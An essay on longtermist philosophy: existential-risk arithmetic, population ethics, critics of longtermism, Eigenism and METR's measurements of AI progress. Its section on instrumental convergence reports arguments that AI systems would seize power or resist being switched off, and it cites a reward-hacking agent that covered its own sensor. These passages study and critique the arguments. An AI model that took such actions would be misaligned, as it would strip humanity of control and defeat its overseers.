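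Settling space changes the result, because the number of people who benefit keeps growing. Tarsney assumes that humanity starts settling space a thousand years from now, expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and supports 300 million people around an average star. The work on existential risk then does more good than the health programmes if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years (a rate of about 0.000135 a year). If they happen once every 100,000 years, it does about 33,000 times as much good.

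Longtermists' best reply is that nobody knows the rate, and the favourable cases are so good that they dominate the average. Suppose Shivani thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events will be as rare as one every million years. The chance of both is one in a million. If both happen, the work on existential risk does 47 million times as much good as the health programmes, so on average it still does at least 47 times as much.

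She could also reject Tarsney's low estimate of what money achieves. If $1 million improved the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Earth supported 100 times as much wellbeing as it does now, the threshold without space settlement would rise to about 0.6% a year. Humanity could plausibly stay below that.

Tarsney concludes that longtermism probably survives, but that we should think in thousands or millions of years, not billions. He also thinks preventing extinction may be a better use of resources than reforming institutions or moral values, because later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail, while extinction is much harder to reverse.

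### If the danger continues

Many people who want to spend more on preventing extinction think the risk is high. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in six by 2100. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risk is high and stays high, reducing it this century is worth much less than these people suppose.

Let v be the value of a century of human life, and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity gets through it, the expected value of the future is

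v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If each century is worth v and carries a 20% risk, the future is worth 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.512v + …, or 4v. If somebody removes all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, humanity is certain to get through this century and has an 80% chance of getting through the next. The sum becomes v + 0.8v + 0.64v + …, or 5v. Removing all of this century's risk therefore adds only v, the value of one more century.

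The same is true at any level of risk, because v/r − v(1 − r)/r always equals v. Removing half of this century's risk is worth half of v, whether that means going from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to prevent, but humanity can also expect a shorter future afterwards. The comparison is worse for pessimists if we count percentage points, because removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

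The bound greatly reduces the figures in the table. If ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20%, preventing a catastrophe now saves an expected 50 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. Shivani's gift for AI safety then saves 5 lives, which is twice as many as the nets save, not 4,000 times as many. *Summary*, which outlines another Thorstad paper, reports his wider complaint that leading models exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

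But this doesn't show that Shivani should buy nets. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points of the 20% risk, instead of 0.1, and $1 billion still prevents 1% of AI catastrophes, her gift saves 500 lives. Without the astronomical numbers, she has to ask how likely the disaster is and how well her money can prevent it, much as she would for any other charity. Thorstad accepts that some of this work may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

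The result changes little if later centuries are more valuable. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth 0.5v. If value doesn't grow, making the same cut in every century adds only 0.56v.

The argument can hold if we are in a time of perils, after which the risk falls to a low level. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

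| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The danger therefore has to end soon, and the risk afterward has to be very low. Thorstad gives the analogy of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do a lot to survive if the danger will last only for the weekend, but if it will last all year, she is almost certain to die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has left.

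Some writers hope that the risk will fall that far because humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how this would happen. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, since people who already consume plenty gain less from consuming more. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who expect a catastrophe blame new technology. Technology meant for safety can also be dangerous, since a machine that steers asteroids away from the Earth could steer them towards it.

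Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only about one in 10,000 this century, and a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars.

In an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) concluded that the arguments for a sharp fall in risk are too weak unless they appeal to AI. He left open the possibility that an AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. This reply is awkward for anyone who thinks AI is the main threat, because it relies on the same technology for safety. Rule by a single authority would also be a form of lock-in, so survival would be valuable only if that authority governed well.

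Shivani can instead reply, as she did to Tarsney, that she doesn't know whether the risk will fall. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it will drop to one in a million per century after this one. If it does, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20,000v. The expected value is therefore at least 200v, about 2,000 times what it would be if she were certain that the risk would stay at 20%. Thorstad's bound holds only for someone who is certain of that. But nearly all the expected value now comes from a case that she considers unlikely.

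### Tiny chances of vast value

Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a million trillion). The gamble saves a million people on average, so anyone who maximises expected lives saved should take it. But it would almost certainly save no one, and the thousand would die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always ranks such gambles above the certain option when the prize is large enough, however small the chance of winning. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

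Denying fanaticism has a drawback too, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020. Suppose we could save 1,000 people for certain. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 seems better. We can repeat this step, each time reducing the chance of success by 1% and multiplying the number saved by ten. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of success is less than one in a trillion, but the number of people the gamble could save is unimaginably large. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than the sure rescue.

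To avoid that conclusion, we must say either that a series of improvements can make things worse, or that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call theories of the second kind timid. They show that these theories lead to extreme caution in other cases, and can make the right choice depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well people are living in a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect.

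Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities may not be so small that acting on them is fanatical. People don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, where the risk of death is about one in a million. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so a government could refuse to act on extremely small probabilities and still spend that money.

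There is no such everyday comparison for Shivani, whose gift has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that people's intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable. Shivani might also consider that 100,000 donors like her could together give the full $1 billion and have a one-in-100,000 chance of saving humanity. It would be strange if each of them were right to refuse.

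Tarsney is more worried, because the long-term option may do better only if the money prevents a catastrophe and humanity also settles space, supports huge populations there and avoids later disasters. He thinks the probability of all of this could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though someone more optimistic could reasonably put it at 10⁻⁸ or more. One reviewer of his paper suggested that the probability of some of these developments might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

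The case for AI safety based on 10¹⁴ future lives is less exposed to this worry because it doesn't require anyone to leave the Earth. But it assumes that humanity can expect to last about a million years, which is incompatible with a 20% risk in every century.

### Doubts about the danger from AI

All these calculations use a probability of an AI catastrophe, and critics dispute that too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June, Thorstad (2026) examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, because power, like money, helps with almost any goal. People who accept this claim, known as instrumental convergence, fear that if a capable AI's goals differed from ours, even unintentionally, it would take control of the world to achieve its own goals.

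Thorstad agrees that power is useful for many goals, but argues that much more is needed to show that an AI would seize so much that humanity permanently lost control. He says money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In his view, an AI would have to care remarkably little about such things to take control from humanity.

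Researchers have found many systems that pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head, because its reward depended on how many dry tomatoes it could see. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

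This is weak evidence about the danger. GPT-4o is an old model, and Thorstad himself calls it far from the best. More importantly, an AI can give the right answer to a moral question and still not act on it during a long task that rewards something else.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open. Being switched off removes those options, so they concluded that such agents would tend to resist it. Thorstad points out that "most" comes from counting the ways to swap rewards among outcomes. Developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a well-raised person likely to harm her.

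He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. Dreamland offers many options, so by the same theorem most agents should choose to go there. If that seems too easy a solution, he argues, we shouldn't take the theorem as a warning about the off switch either.

Thorstad concludes only that such doubts may make poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. Showing that an argument is incomplete doesn't show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. If there are 10¹⁴ lives to come and each dollar prevents the same share of catastrophes, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to fall from 0.1% to below one in four million before Shivani would do more good by buying bed nets. But if she also expects a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the chance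 only has to fall below 0.05%. Doubts about AI risk therefore make the most difference for people who already expect humanity's future to be short.

His objections also don't apply to a dictator who uses an AI to stay in power, because that danger comes from the AI obeying its owner.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Even if the argument survives all these objections, Greaves and Tarsney think it supports much less than many of its admirers believe. It most directly supports minimal longtermism, the view that it is extremely important for donors, people choosing careers and some policymakers to direct much more effort towards the dangers of a few technologies, such as AI and engineered diseases. Expansive longtermism goes further, holding that many kinds of project greatly improve the far future, that distant effects determine which option is best in nearly every decision, and that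 this would remain true even if the world spent more than half its income on such projects.

Greaves and Tarsney find a few plausible additions to the list of projects. Preventing war between great powers would reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and better forecasting would help people foresee other dangers. They also think long-term charitable funds and the settlement of space are promising. They are less convinced by the case for faster economic growth, because if living standards eventually level off, growing faster now only brings people to the same level sooner. They are also very uncertain about attempts to improve moral values permanently, since people have pushed those values in opposite directions for thousands of years and there is no obvious way to make an improvement last.

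The claim about nearly every decision can sound absurd. A nutritious breakfast might make someone slightly more productive at work, which would raise economic growth very slightly. If growth affects humanity's long-term prospects at all, and the future is vast enough, that effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney find such reasoning suggestive but inconclusive. It also raises the problem of cluelessness again, because they aren't sure whether faster growth makes existential catastrophe more or less likely.

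How much the world should spend depends on how much better the long-term projects are. In their example, the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, or 0.001% of its income, and each doubling of that spending adds the same amount of good. If another dollar spent this way does ten times as much good as giving it to someone who lives on $500 a year, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, leaving around $3,600 a year for each person to live on.

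Greaves and Tarsney believe that longtermists disagree by at least this much. Such large disagreements can easily arise. For example, Shivani's gift for AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets if humanity can expect a million years on Earth, but only twice as much if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century.

Spending 71% of world income could mean that most people worked on preventing disasters, living on rice and beans with little healthcare and no money for the arts. Greaves and Tarsney think a different result is somewhat more likely, because direct work on dangerous technologies might soon run out of good uses for money. The best remaining ways to reduce the risk might then be good government, education and a prosperous population, which people want anyway. They also doubt that a society organised entirely around preventing disasters could last, because people would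 burn out or rebel.

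## From 1984 to 2026: to whom a duty to the far future is owed, and how much it can demand

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) showed that it is surprisingly hard to identify anyone in the future who has a claim on people alive now. Yet it seems that someone must have such a claim if people alive now should give up income, or wait longer for new medicines, for the sake of the far future.

### The non-identity problem

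Parfit imagined a community that can deplete or conserve its natural resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. Depletion seems plainly wrong, but the choice also changes which couples meet and when they conceive, and even a split second's delay would probably lead to a different child. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would exist if nobody had invented railways or cars. After two centuries, practically everyone would owe their existence to the community's choice.

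If these people have hard lives that are still worth living, they can't say that conservation would have been better for them, because with conservation they would never have existed. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for somebody, depletion was not wrong.

Decisions about AI also affect who is born. Suppose a government can let companies release a powerful system now or make them test it for ten years first. Early release makes people richer for a while, but it also lets a small group take lasting control. In 2250, ten billion people live at level 40, on a scale where 0 is a life just barely not worth having and 100 is an excellent one. With testing, the same number would live at 70. The two populations would have hardly anyone in common, so almost nobody living at 40 can complain that she would otherwise have lived at 70. Likewise, if the delay left later people poorer without making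 them safer, almost none of them could complain that early release would have been better for them.

People alive today, and children already conceived, can still complain, since they exist whatever the government decides. The non-identity problem therefore matters little for an AI disaster in the next ten years, when most of the victims would be people who already exist, but a great deal for a lock-in that lasts for centuries.

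### Explaining what went wrong

A few philosophers accept that choices like early release are not wrong. Most look for another explanation of why they are wrong, and the simplest is to compare the outcomes without asking whom the choice is worse for. The future with testing contains 700 billion units of wellbeing and the future with early release contains 400 billion, so on the total view testing is better, even though it is better for nobody in particular.

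The total view becomes awkward when the numbers of people differ. If early release led to 20 billion people at level 40, the total would be 800 billion, and the total view would favour that outcome. It would favour a trillion people at level 1 even more. Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion", though some philosophers reply that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. Near the end of his life, Parfit proposed counting both the total benefit and the size of the benefit to each person (*Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, 2017). A large benefit to one person could then outweigh a larger total of tiny benefits.

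Another reply is that we have duties to whoever comes to exist. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report that some philosophers think we owe these duties to types of people, such as the residents of a city in 2150. On this view, a mayor who neglects the sea wall makes the city's future residents worse off as a group, even if different people would have lived there had she maintained it. We usually think about schools in this way, since they have to be safe for pupils who are not yet born. But a sceptic can still say that each actual resident is no worse off than she would otherwise have been.

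A rights violation gives future people a more definite complaint. Many political philosophers believe that we owe it to future people not to create them in conditions where others will violate their rights, or where they will fall below some minimum standard of living. A woman born in 2250 under a regime that uses AI to read everyone's messages can object to the spying, even if she would not exist without the regime. But this view covers fewer cases. If nobody violates the rights of the people living at 40, and 40 is above the minimum, early release did them no wrong, despite the missing 30 points.

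Another reply is based on probability. Before the government decides, any particular person who might live in 2250 is extremely unlikely to be born, whichever option it chooses. If her chance is about the same either way, testing improves her prospects, because she would have a better life if she were born. That would be a reason to test for her sake. But her chance of existing is so small that her expected loss from early release is tiny and can hardly explain why that choice seems seriously wrong.

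### A ruined world and an empty one

A duty not to leave later people a ruined world is different from a duty to bring more people into existence. The philosopher Jan Narveson captured the difference by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Duties to whoever comes to exist, and rights against bad conditions, support only the first duty. If humanity dies out, the city has no residents in 2150 whose rights could be at risk. Schmidt and Barrett ask whom we would have treated unjustly if no one came to exist.

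The cosmic endowment argument depends on something close to the claim about creating people, though it doesn't require anybody to have children. It works only if the absence of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives is a loss large enough to outweigh what matters to people who are already here.

Part of the argument holds without this. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen shows that effects on how well later people live can alone make the stakes enormous. Mogensen's example assumes that the best future is the one with the highest average wellbeing. A trillion people will ever live, each at wellbeing level 10, except that an illness will reduce 1,000 of the first 100 billion to 0. Curing them adds 10,000 units of wellbeing. Making life 1% better for the 900 billion people still to come adds 90 billion units, so even a one-in-nine-million chance of doing that is as good as the cure.

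He also considers the asymmetry, the view that we have no reason to create happy lives but strong reasons not to create miserable ones. Tay-Sachs disease, which causes severe suffering and early death in children, affects about one newborn in 320,000. If 10¹⁶ people are still to come, more than 30 billion of them would be born with it at that rate. On this view the far future matters enormously, but the aim is to prevent suffering. Settling the galaxy could make things worse, because even a very fortunate civilisation would contain some terrible lives. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has good reason to care who controls advanced AI, but no reason to want it used to populate the galaxy.

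### What the stakes could demand

Mogensen argues that utilitarianism requires the rich to put the far future ahead of the poor, so philosophers who have long complained that it requires them to give up too much for the poor have misunderstood it. If 10¹⁶ lives are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. A utilitarian who could reduce it by slightly more than that should do so, even if it meant leaving 100 million people to die. Unless helping people in poverty also happens to be the best way to protect the far future, which would be a striking coincidence, a utilitarian's duty to the future overrides every duty to help people who are badly off now.

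Cowen goes further and suggests that utilitarians may struggle to avoid the conclusion that we should take money from the poor and give it to the rich. The rich earn higher returns, and the resulting faster growth could benefit everyone who comes later. Mogensen mentions one obvious doubt, that inequality may slow growth.

A personal prerogative seems to offer some protection, because it lets people give their own lives extra weight. In the simplest version, a person has to do something only if it maximises

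her own wellbeing + (1/k) × everyone else's wellbeing

where k is how many times more she may count herself than a stranger. To refuse to die for the tiny reduction in risk just described, she needs a k of at least 100 million. But with that k, she could also refuse to take a risk of slightly more than one in a million to save 100 strangers for certain. That is about the risk of a 500-mile drive. If we allow even a 1% chance that the future will contain vast numbers of digital minds, k has to exceed 10²⁰. She could then refuse a one-in-ten-billion risk of death that would save everyone alive.

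A fixed limit, such as a tenth of her income, avoids these absurd weights. But it would let her refuse to give 11% even when the extra 1% would save a billion people, so most of us would want the limit to rise in an emergency. More importantly, a limit protects only the giver. If she owes a tenth of her income and the far future has the strongest claim on it, a hungry family still gets nothing.

Some philosophers say that nobody has to do more than her share would be if everyone did theirs. This limit makes the fight against poverty much less demanding, because there are many well-off people to divide the cost. It doesn't do the same for the far future, because in the saving model that economists took from Ramsey, a generation's share can be nearly all of its income even when every generation does its part. We would have less reason to make sacrifices for later people if they were going to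 squander what we saved or gamble with dangerous technology, so we owe more the more we can trust them to comply.

Mogensen doubts that the usual arguments for requiring only a fair share from each person justify our doing less because our ancestors saved too little. One argument is that your duty remains yours even if I could perform it for you, but the dead can no longer perform theirs. The other is that people will shirk if they expect others to cover for them, but that expectation can't influence anyone who has already died.

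Defenders of utilitarianism used to answer the objection that it demands too much by saying that other theories demand more, since they let the rich keep their money and leave the poor without help. That answer fails when the money goes to the far future. By Parfit's reasoning, most future people are no worse off if we do nothing for them, while someone who dies of malaria for lack of a bednet is much worse off. Mogensen had found the answer impressive, and its failure inclines him to think utilitarianism less plausible. His argument can therefore be taken as a reason to reject utilitarianism rather than to stop buying bednets.

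### Claims that belong to the living

We need duties to particular people, which Schmidt and Barrett call directed duties, to explain why the hungry family should get something. Suppose an AI company's data centre contaminates a town's water. The company owes the residents compensation, and it can't settle that debt by giving the money to AI safety research, however much good that would do. Parents also have special obligations to their children, and employers owe workers the wages they promised. Some philosophers think economic justice, too, depends on living under the same government or contributing to one another's lives. Such ties weaken over the generations, although Rawls thought each generation must at least pass on just institutions.

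Living people can also object to risks that others impose on them. Releasing a system that might kill someone is different from failing to buy her a bednet. We let other people drive near us because the danger from each driver is tiny and almost everyone benefits from roads. But if a company believes that its next system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, releasing it means 80 million expected deaths among people who mostly had no say. Bostrom has calculated that people now alive might gain from accepting a considerable risk, but his calculation does not show that they consent to it.

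Usually this right and longtermism favour the same policies. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the chance that everyone dies saves 800,000 living people in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. Schmidt and Barrett cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that most measures against extinction pass rich countries' ordinary cost-benefit tests even if only present people count.

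Duties to present and future people conflict when protecting the future harms people now. Bostrom has asked what governments should do if people could one day build something as destructive as a nuclear weapon in a garage, and whether preventing this might require surveillance of everybody. Counting more future lives makes such surveillance easier to justify.

Even a good policy may lack legitimacy, meaning the government has no right to impose it. Common theories trace this right to the consent of citizens, a fair democratic process, or reasons that all reasonable people could accept. Many longtermist policies have none of these. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that climate change may be a serious enough emergency to legitimize unusual powers, and someone could say the same about AI. Schmidt and Barrett expect most theorists to disagree. Few people think a government can gain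 the right to rule just by doing enough good, even though it can lose that right by acting terribly. An emergency that lasts as long as the future is at stake would never end, and permanent emergency powers could themselves cause a lock-in.

Tyler John argues that a government needs to be legitimate to future people as well, because it has the same kind of power over them as over us. Ludvig Beckman replies that we don't rule future people, since they can repeal our laws. His reply works for an ordinary tax law, but not for an AI that enforces its makers' values forever, because future people couldn't undo it.

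### Democracy, equality and justice

Schmidt and Barrett think longtermism is easier to defend for institutions than for individuals. We let people favour their friends, but we don't want legislators to do so when they write laws. A government is also far more likely than one donor to make a difference, so it has less need to gamble on tiny probabilities. Taxpayers still bear the cost, though, and some may find this too demanding.

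A duty to the far future seems to conflict with democracy, because elections encourage politicians to think a few years ahead and people who don't exist yet can't vote. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say, perhaps future people need representatives. But the non-identity problem makes it unclear whom a decision affects when it also determines who will exist.

Schmidt and Barrett give reasons to doubt that handing power to experts or an authoritarian government would be better for the far future. They point out that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. The only systematic study they know of finds that democracies do more for later generations, though this could be partly because most rich countries are democracies. And if nobody is much good at predicting the far future, experts have little advantage over a large and varied group of citizens.

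Equality can be a reason to favour either present or future people. If later people will be richer, it is a reason to spend more on people now. Cowen thinks longtermists should care much more about growth than about how income is distributed. Schmidt, in work with Daan Juijn, replies that more equal societies probably pollute less and are harder for a rich elite to capture. That could matter for centuries if AI makes a few people extraordinarily rich.

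Justice is more puzzling. If we have a duty to promote it wherever we can, most of the people it could help may live in the far future. But if justice is the absence of injustice, human extinction would achieve it. If it is instead a good that we should increase, a large country would seem more just than a small one merely because more people live there.

Schmidt and Barrett think much of the evidence that these values agree with longtermism is speculative. Relying on this evidence also gives democracy rather weak protection, because someone who supports elections only for their long-run results has little reason to accept an election result that she expects to lead to catastrophe.

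### Crary, Torres and Schliesser

Other critics reject the way longtermists frame the question. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), denies that we can work out what is right by adding up wellbeing from "the point of view of the universe". She argues that to understand why a group suffers, we have to know the history of the institutions that oppress it, which these sums leave out. She doesn't settle whether adding happy people makes the world better, because she thinks the question arises only from a bad method. She also objects that longtermists treat climate change as less urgent than rogue AI because it is less likely to kill everyone. Climate change is already killing people, and racialised and Indigenous groups suffer most.

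Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, applies this to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in most or all fields. She argues that longtermism lets them present their business as philanthropy and play down biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use. In her view, forecasts of digital happiness "don't justify neglecting harms AI is causing now". She adds that technology billionaires fund the institutes that make these ideas respectable, such as the Future of Life Institute, which received $650 million from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin in 2021. But that institute also acted against the companies' interests when it published the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments.

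In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile Torres calls longtermism a secular religion that serves the preferences of elites. Torres argues that it turns morality into an "abstract numbers game" in which even the Holocaust looks small beside trillions of future lives, giving believers a "moral excuse" to play down similar atrocities in future. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded longtermist projects, Torres warned in Salon (2022) that the view could "justify" far worse acts than fraud. Torres does want people to care about the long term, and *Is our future to be decided by the people most isolated from reality?* (2023) quotes advice to do so but to "reject the ideology of longtermism".

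Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, asks what authority MacAskill and his allies have to legislate for the future. He complains that MacAskill, in his book, credits the end of slavery largely to moral campaigners such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay and barely discusses the Haitian revolution. If political conflict matters as much as this complaint implies, we can't expect a few thoughtful people to secure a good future with AI just by choosing the right values.

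Some of these criticisms concern how people use longtermism, not whether it is true. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, accept that a true theory could still be easy to abuse. A company that cites Bostrom to justify racing ahead reverses his argument, which puts safety far above speed. Greaves and MacAskill also make an exception for serious side-constraints. Torres could fairly reply that someone who believes trillions of lives are at stake may violate a side-constraint anyway.

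Crary's objection to the method is more fundamental, but it leaves a practical problem. A government that can't afford both flood defences and pandemic vaccines still has to compare the claims of the people each would help, though knowing the history of an injustice can change how it weighs them.

### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, bases concern for the future on a broad kind of self-interest. He describes each of us as a pattern of memories, values, relationships and projects, and other people carry parts of that pattern. A husband may remember years that nobody else does, and a daughter may share her mother's way of seeing the world. We should judge an outcome by

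S = Σ (c × w)

where w is the wellbeing of each person, animal or AI, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how much of our pattern it carries. An egoist sets c at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks prefers something in between. He also divides the credit for shared information among all who carry it, so a private memory counts for more than a common language.

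Information gets lost as people pass it on, so our connection to later generations fades. If that connection halves every 25 years, people living 50 years from now count a quarter as much as people today, those 400 years away about 1/65,000 as much, and those a million years away practically not at all. Hendrycks concludes that we have a profound duty to our children and grandchildren, but need not "bleed the present dry" for strangers in the deep future. He answers the non-identity problem by arguing that a generation that leaves a ruined world damages the continuation of its own pattern, whoever carries it, so we don't have to find a victim.

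He says the mathematics of information makes an arbitrary discount rate unnecessary. But the theorem he relies on, the data processing inequality, shows only that passing information along a chain cannot add information about the original. It doesn't determine how quickly the information fades, so we would still have to estimate the rate, and good archives or carefully copied digital minds might preserve the information for a very long time.

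The formula also limits how much population size can matter. Suppose ten billion people at wellbeing 80 carry a community's whole pattern, and a tenth of that pattern is generic, such as basic biology and language. The community's score is 80. Now add 90 billion strangers at wellbeing 1 who share only the generic part. They take nine-tenths of the credit for that part, so the score falls by 0.9 × 0.1 × 79, or about 7 points. Adding trillions more would not raise it. The formula therefore avoids the repugnant conclusion and gives the community a reason not to let vast numbers of barely contented AIs replace it. It also makes most of the cosmic endowment worth little to us unless the people who settle it have much in common with us.

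However, the score would fall even if the strangers lived at 79. It seems odd to count 90 billion excellent lives as a loss because the people already there are slightly happier. Hendrycks answers that newcomers can add value by building their own history with the community. Eigenism also offers little to the people Crary worries about most, since a poor stranger on another continent may carry almost as little of a rich person's pattern as a distant descendant does. Hendrycks does think preventing a catastrophe for a stranger can be worth a small sacrifice.

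Under a theory in which our own continuation has value, we also have a reason to keep later people similar to ourselves. Hendrycks allows for growth, and his formula includes a penalty for uniformity. But a European in 1600 who applied it would have counted the end of slavery and heresy trials as partly a loss, because her descendants would no longer share her values.

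## 2025–2026: how fast AI progress moved the argument about influence

People can do more for later generations at some times than at others. In 2020, MacAskill argued that the most influential people had probably not been born yet. By 2025, he thought the next five or ten years might be among the most critical in history.

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

He explained the change in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He contrasts two ways of predicting the future. The first starts from broad patterns. On this view, we could be living at any time in history, and technology has advanced at a fairly steady rate for a century, so we should expect neither a decisive moment nor a sudden acceleration. The second looks at what drives those patterns. For example, in early 2020, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases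 seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change, however stable it had been.

MacAskill has informally compared the two since 2017. He thinks people who reasoned in the second way better predicted the pandemic, the arrival of a vaccine, the spread of solar power and AI progress. Some of them bet money on their forecasts and earned far more than the market.

This is a short list, and successful forecasts are easier to remember than failed ones. MacAskill wishes he had tested the two approaches more formally. He also says that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, tend to use the first approach and don't share many of his views.

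He has two further reasons, both about AI. In 2017 he had little evidence about how AI might improve itself, but by 2025 models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research. Investment in AI was also growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If AI takes up 1% of the world economy and its share doubles every year, it reaches 64% after six years, so the doubling has to stop soon. Until then, we should expect unusually fast progress.

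### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research centre Forethought, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Even without one, they expect a century's progress in about a decade, as long as AI can take over much of the work of human researchers.

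MacAskill suggests imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought that with 24 hours to decide instead of 13 days, the US government would probably have taken much riskier action.

Not everything would speed up. New drugs would still need human trials, and a study of how childhood diet affects lifespan would still take about 70 years. Parliaments would deliberate at their usual speed while inventions arrived ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to face decisions, many of them hard to reverse, about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, claims to resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. A superintelligence that shared our goals might solve some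 of these problems, but others would arise before anyone had built one.

This also affects how much a donor gains by waiting. A fund earning 5% a year grows 131-fold in a century but only by 63% in a decade. If a century's important decisions fall within ten years, a donor who saves for them gains little from growth.

### What METR measured

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, so a 27-hour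 horizon in November 2026 would become nearly seven working weeks a year later.

Between 2019 and 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. The November figure doesn't show that the trend is still accelerating, though, because in January METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is slightly shorter.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours might be 12 or 62.

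Models do worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI will help humanity choose its values wisely before a lock-in.

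Everyday work may be harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, AI may be much further from running a research project alone than METR's trend suggests.

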